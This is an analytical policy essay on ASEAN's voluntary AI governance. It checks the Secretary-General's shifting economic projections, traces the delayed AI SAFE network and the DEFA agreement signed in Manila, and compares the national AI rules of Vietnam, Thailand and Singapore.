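Kao usually opens his case for AI by citing a study by Kearney, a management consultancy, for the claim that AI could raise ASEAN's GDP by 10 to 18%, or "nearly" US$1 trillion, by 2030. ASEAN's bulletin gives the same study's figure as "up to" US$1 trillion, which seems more accurate because Kao's wording applies the top figure to the whole range. A trillion dollars is 18% of an economy of about US$5.6 trillion, a plausible size for ASEAN in 2030 given that its GDP was almost US$4 trillion in 2024. A 10% gain would be only about US$560 billion. By July 2026, Kao had dropped the lower figure and spoke of an uplift of "up to 18%".

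In the op-ed, Kao cited a much smaller figure from a Google report, US$270 billion, which is roughly a quarter of the Kearney figure and about 7% of the region's 2024 GDP. The two estimates do not necessarily conflict, because the studies may measure different things and Kao gave no target year for Google's. But he never explained the change, and he returned to Kearney's range the following May. Google sells AI and cloud services, and the op-ed also praises the company's data centres in Thailand and Indonesia. Even the lower figure would be a large gain, so Kao's argument does not depend on the higher one.

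Kao's statements about the US$2 trillion figure for the region's digital economy have changed more. In August and October 2025, he said that the digital economy would reach US$1 trillion by 2030 and that DEFA "could potentially double" this. In November, he wrote that DEFA "will unlock" US$2 trillion. This wording presented the outcome as certain and credited the agreement with the entire sum instead of only the second trillion. In Hanoi in January 2026, he cited projections of "up to" US$2 trillion without making them depend on DEFA.

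In Beijing that May he restored the distinction, forecasting a digital economy of US$1 trillion, or up to US$2 trillion with DEFA. Later in the same speech, however, he used the US$2 trillion figure for a different measure, saying that DEFA could raise AI's contribution to GDP to that amount. By July he was describing the digital economy as "projected to reach US$2 trillion by 2030", without the DEFA condition, and citing *e-Conomy SEA 2025*, the same industry report he had cited in May for US$1 trillion. The condition matters because the larger figure came from a study of what DEFA might achieve, and members had not yet signed the agreement.

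His figures for China's digital economy are even further apart. In May he put it at about 14 trillion yuan (roughly US$2 trillion), or 10.5% of GDP, citing China's statistics bureau. In July he put it at US$9.7 trillion, more than half of GDP, citing a recruitment website. The gap probably reflects a narrow and a broad definition of "digital economy". Kao gave neither definition, which makes it hard to compare China with ASEAN, as he did in both speeches.

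In Kuala Lumpur in 2025, he also cited the UN advisory body's report *Governing AI for Humanity*. He said that only seven of the UN's 193 members were engaged in major AI governance initiatives, "leaving 118 countries" on the sidelines. Those figures leave 68 members unaccounted for. They make sense if seven countries take part in all the initiatives the UN body examined, 118 take part in none, and the other 68 take part in some. By counting only the seven as engaged, Kao made participation look much rarer than it is.

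## Has the voluntary approach led to the coherence Kao describes?

So far, ASEAN members share principles through a consistent set of voluntary documents on AI, but their national rules differ. Vietnam has had a binding AI law since 1 March 2026, Thailand has a draft, and Singapore still relies mainly on guidance. A company that sells the same AI system in all three countries cannot assume that meeting one country's rules will satisfy the others'.

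Kao's claim has become more modest. In July 2025 he spoke of a framework for "coherent AI regulations". A year later he said ASEAN's framework had built consensus on the need for "a coherent strategy in promoting AI deployment". The later claim is easier to defend, because governments can share a strategy for promoting AI while passing quite different laws to regulate it.

### The Expanded Guide and the Roadmap

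The digital ministers approved two additions to the Guide in January 2025. The Expanded Guide covers generative AI, where the original's advice on human control is hard to apply. A loan officer can check each refusal a credit-scoring model recommends, but nobody can approve every sentence a chatbot writes to customers.

The Expanded Guide addresses six risks that ASEAN had already listed in 2024, including convincing mistakes, deepfakes and inherited bias. It adds recommendations for policymakers under nine headings. These include dividing responsibility between the firms that build a model and those that use it, reporting serious incidents, testing models, and marking AI-made content so that people can trace its origin. The headings closely follow a framework that Singapore published in 2024, so Singapore's influence continued after the first Guide.

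The Responsible AI Roadmap sets out steps for governments to take between 2025 and 2030. It is not binding either. In July 2026, Kao said that AI SAFE, the planned safety network, would pave the way for the Roadmap's "effective implementation". By then a quarter of the Roadmap's six years had passed, and the network did not formally exist.

### AI SAFE

ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration on AI SAFE at their Kuala Lumpur summit on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, had led the project. Its digital ministry ran a feasibility study and consulted the other members (MyDIGITAL, *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network*, 2025). The network is to follow the Guide, the Expanded Guide and the Roadmap.

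According to *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, by the civil society digital policy project CADE, AI SAFE will share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards. It will support two existing groups, the senior digital officials and the working group on AI governance that the ministers welcomed along with the Guide. The declaration also names civil society as a partner, which is an advance on the Guide if its consultation was as narrow as Fong's account suggests.

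AI SAFE will have little power because it will be voluntary and non-binding, and must respect national sovereignty. In Beijing in May 2026, Kao suggested that it could help test whether AI models comply with rules, which is not among the functions that CADE lists. The network could perhaps test models for a government that asked, but it would need skilled staff and money. The leaders left ministers to work out the "sustainable funding model".

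The timetable for the ASEAN AI Safety Network has slipped. In his *Special Address at the ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* in August, Kao (2025) looked forward to the network's "formal establishment by early 2026". The plan was still on course that December, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025). Malaysia was to present a detailed proposal to the digital ministers in January, and the headquarters would follow early in the year. A secretariat would run the network under the direction of a council of senior officials.

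The ministers met in January 2026 and endorsed the declaration their leaders had already adopted. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced afterwards that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). It is less clear whether the ministers also settled the budget and working arrangements. In July, Kao said the network "will be formally established within this year".

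A delay of some months is not unusual for a new international body, and Kao never hid it. But in both speeches he also called AI SAFE "the world's first regionally endorsed AI Safety Network", and a network can be endorsed before it is established. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* treats the declaration itself as establishing the network, and many listeners probably assumed the same.

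### The November 2026 summit

The clearest result of the Manila summit was DEFA, the digital economy agreement. Economic ministers from all eleven members signed it on 14 November, the day before the summit opened (Silvestre, *Asean signs digital economy pact as PH pushes responsible AI adoption*, 2026). At the opening ceremony, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines handed the agreement to Kao (Xinhua, *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines*, 2026).

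DEFA is legally binding and contains common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. Cepeda (2026) reports in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* that it will enter into force 180 days after signing. That is 13 May 2027, somewhat later than the "early 2027" that ASEAN's Secretariat has promised.

The agreement does not turn the Guide into law. Kao described its AI provisions as "cooperation in emerging technologies", and a duty on governments to cooperate does not require a company to test its product for bias. The first projects are also likely to be in areas other than AI. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, named digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents.

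DEFA is still important to the argument about AI rules because of how its negotiators handled differences between members. According to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026), Gan said the agreement reflects members' different levels of readiness. Countries that are ready can start an initiative, and the others can join later. Gan told reporters that ASEAN would not have to move at the pace of "the slowest member". ASEAN can therefore write a binding agreement without requiring Laos to do everything at the same time as Singapore.

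New figures also cast doubt on Kao's growth forecast. A report by Google, Temasek and Bain, which Cepeda cites through Singapore's trade ministry, puts the region's digital economy at US$368 billion in 2026 and projects that it will pass US$1 trillion by 2035. Kao said in July that it would reach US$2 trillion by 2030. Unless he was using a broader measure, the digital economy would have to grow by more than 50% a year to reach that figure.

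It is unclear whether the summit also launched AI SAFE or adopted the planned declaration on AI for small firms. Xinhua's report mentions neither, but it covers only the opening day of a three-day meeting. In May, the leaders "looked forward to the adoption" of the declaration, which they hoped would lead to "concrete, region-wide actions", according to ASEAN (2026). Kao said in July that it would come with an action plan and build skills through partnerships with business. Such training could help with Fong's worry that small firms cannot afford the Guide's safeguards, if it covers safe use as well as productivity.

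Other announcements in Manila concerned AI safety more directly. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security on 17 November, according to *ASEAN* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam. Malaysia called for closer cooperation with China on governance frameworks and regulatory safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026).

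Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI develops or how governments control it, according to The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026). His position is awkward because his government endorsed the Guide, which lets companies judge the risk of their own systems. Anwar may simply want more than ASEAN would agree to in 2024.

### What member states have done

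Vietnam has moved furthest from the voluntary approach. Its National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, less than two years after the digital ministers endorsed the Guide. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Providers must classify a system before putting it into use, and high-risk systems must pass a compliance assessment. The law also covers foreign companies operating in Vietnam. Firms with systems already in use have extra time to comply, and those in health, education and finance have the longest.

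The Guide also calls for much of this, including risk assessment, human control and openness with users. The resemblance does not show that Vietnam's legislators relied on the Guide, because they could have taken the same ideas from the EU. Vietnam's law is also much closer to the EU's than to the Guide in its legal force.

Thailand began working on AI legislation before the Guide was published. In 2025 its Electronic Transactions Development Agency consulted the public on draft principles for a law. Regulators in each sector would decide which uses are high-risk and which to prohibit. This would give Thai regulators some of the flexibility that the Guide gives companies, but their decisions would be legally binding. The Guide does not prohibit any uses, so at least the prohibitions cannot have come from it.

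Singapore has kept mostly to voluntary guidance, and in January 2026 it published a new framework for AI agents. Its approach is the most consistent with the Guide, but this is weak evidence that the Guide influenced it. Singapore published its first model framework in 2019, five years before the Guide, so most of the influence went from Singapore to the Guide.

These three countries therefore do not show that the Guide brought national rules closer together. It may have had more effect in countries that had no AI policy in 2024, where officials could use it as a first draft. Even there, judging its effect would require knowing what officials would have written without it, since UNESCO and the OECD offered similar principles.

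### Do companies use it?

In his August 2025 and July 2026 speeches, Kao did not say how many companies follow the Guide. The number would be hard to collect, because a company can fill in the risk template without showing it to anyone. A survey would help, especially if it asked firms what they had changed because of the Guide. Without one, it is impossible to say whether the Guide has succeeded as the practical tool the ministers described.

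Banks have provided some indirect evidence. *ASEAN banks push common Artificial Intelligence governance framework* (Magsaysay, 2026) reports that the region's banking associations agreed to advance a common baseline and a roadmap for governing AI in banks at a meeting of the ASEAN Banking Council in Manila in November 2026. The banks evidently see value in common rules, but their decision also suggests that the Guide had not already given them the "baseline standard" that Kao says it provides. They may have found it too general, since ASEAN wrote it for every industry.

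### Should ASEAN make some rules binding?

*Beyond the Guide*, a commentary on FULCRUM, the website of Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, favours binding rules for particular uses or harms of AI rather than for AI in general. Singapore has no general AI law, but in 2024 it banned deepfakes of candidates during elections. Regional rules of this kind are attractive because deepfakes and online fraud cross borders easily, and a victim in one country can do little about a company in another that ignores voluntary advice.

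Trajano, who surveyed the region's national rules for RSIS in 2023, defended adaptable guidance in 2025 because ASEAN's members have very unequal capacity. A government without specialists cannot inspect AI systems. If it passes a law it cannot enforce, honest firms will bear the costs of complying while others ignore the law. A country with few technical staff also benefits from guidance it can adopt one piece at a time.

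Trajano's point is a strong objection to a regional copy of the EU's AI Act, but a weaker one to a short list of duties. Requiring companies to label deepfakes or report serious incidents would take far less expertise than running technical inspections. DEFA also shows that members can agree to binding commitments and still carry them out at different speeds.

The time it takes to negotiate a treaty is a better argument for the voluntary route. Negotiations on DEFA began in September 2023 and took more than three years to reach a signature, even though they covered subjects where every member expected to gain from trade. If ASEAN had insisted on an AI treaty in 2023, its members might still be negotiating, and Vietnam might have passed its law before any common text existed. The choice in 2024 was probably between a voluntary guide and nothing. It may be different now that members have two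 years of experience and at least one national law to learn from.

Liu (2026) describes the result as a voluntary regional floor beneath diverging national laws. This is more accurate than Kao's "coherent AI regulations" because it accounts for both the common principles and the different laws. But "floor" has the same weakness as Kao's "baseline", since companies are free to fall below it.

Kao said at the UK–ASEAN summit in October 2025 that harmonising regulations would take sustained effort, which also fits Liu's description better. If ASEAN's regulations were already coherent, most of that work would be done.

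Coherence need not mean identical laws, however. ASEAN's stated aim was to make national frameworks work together, and it could pursue this even if Vietnam keeps its law and Singapore never passes one. For example, a regulator in Hanoi might accept test results a company had prepared for customers in Singapore instead of requiring new ones. Once AI SAFE has a budget and staff, it could help members agree on which tests to trust.
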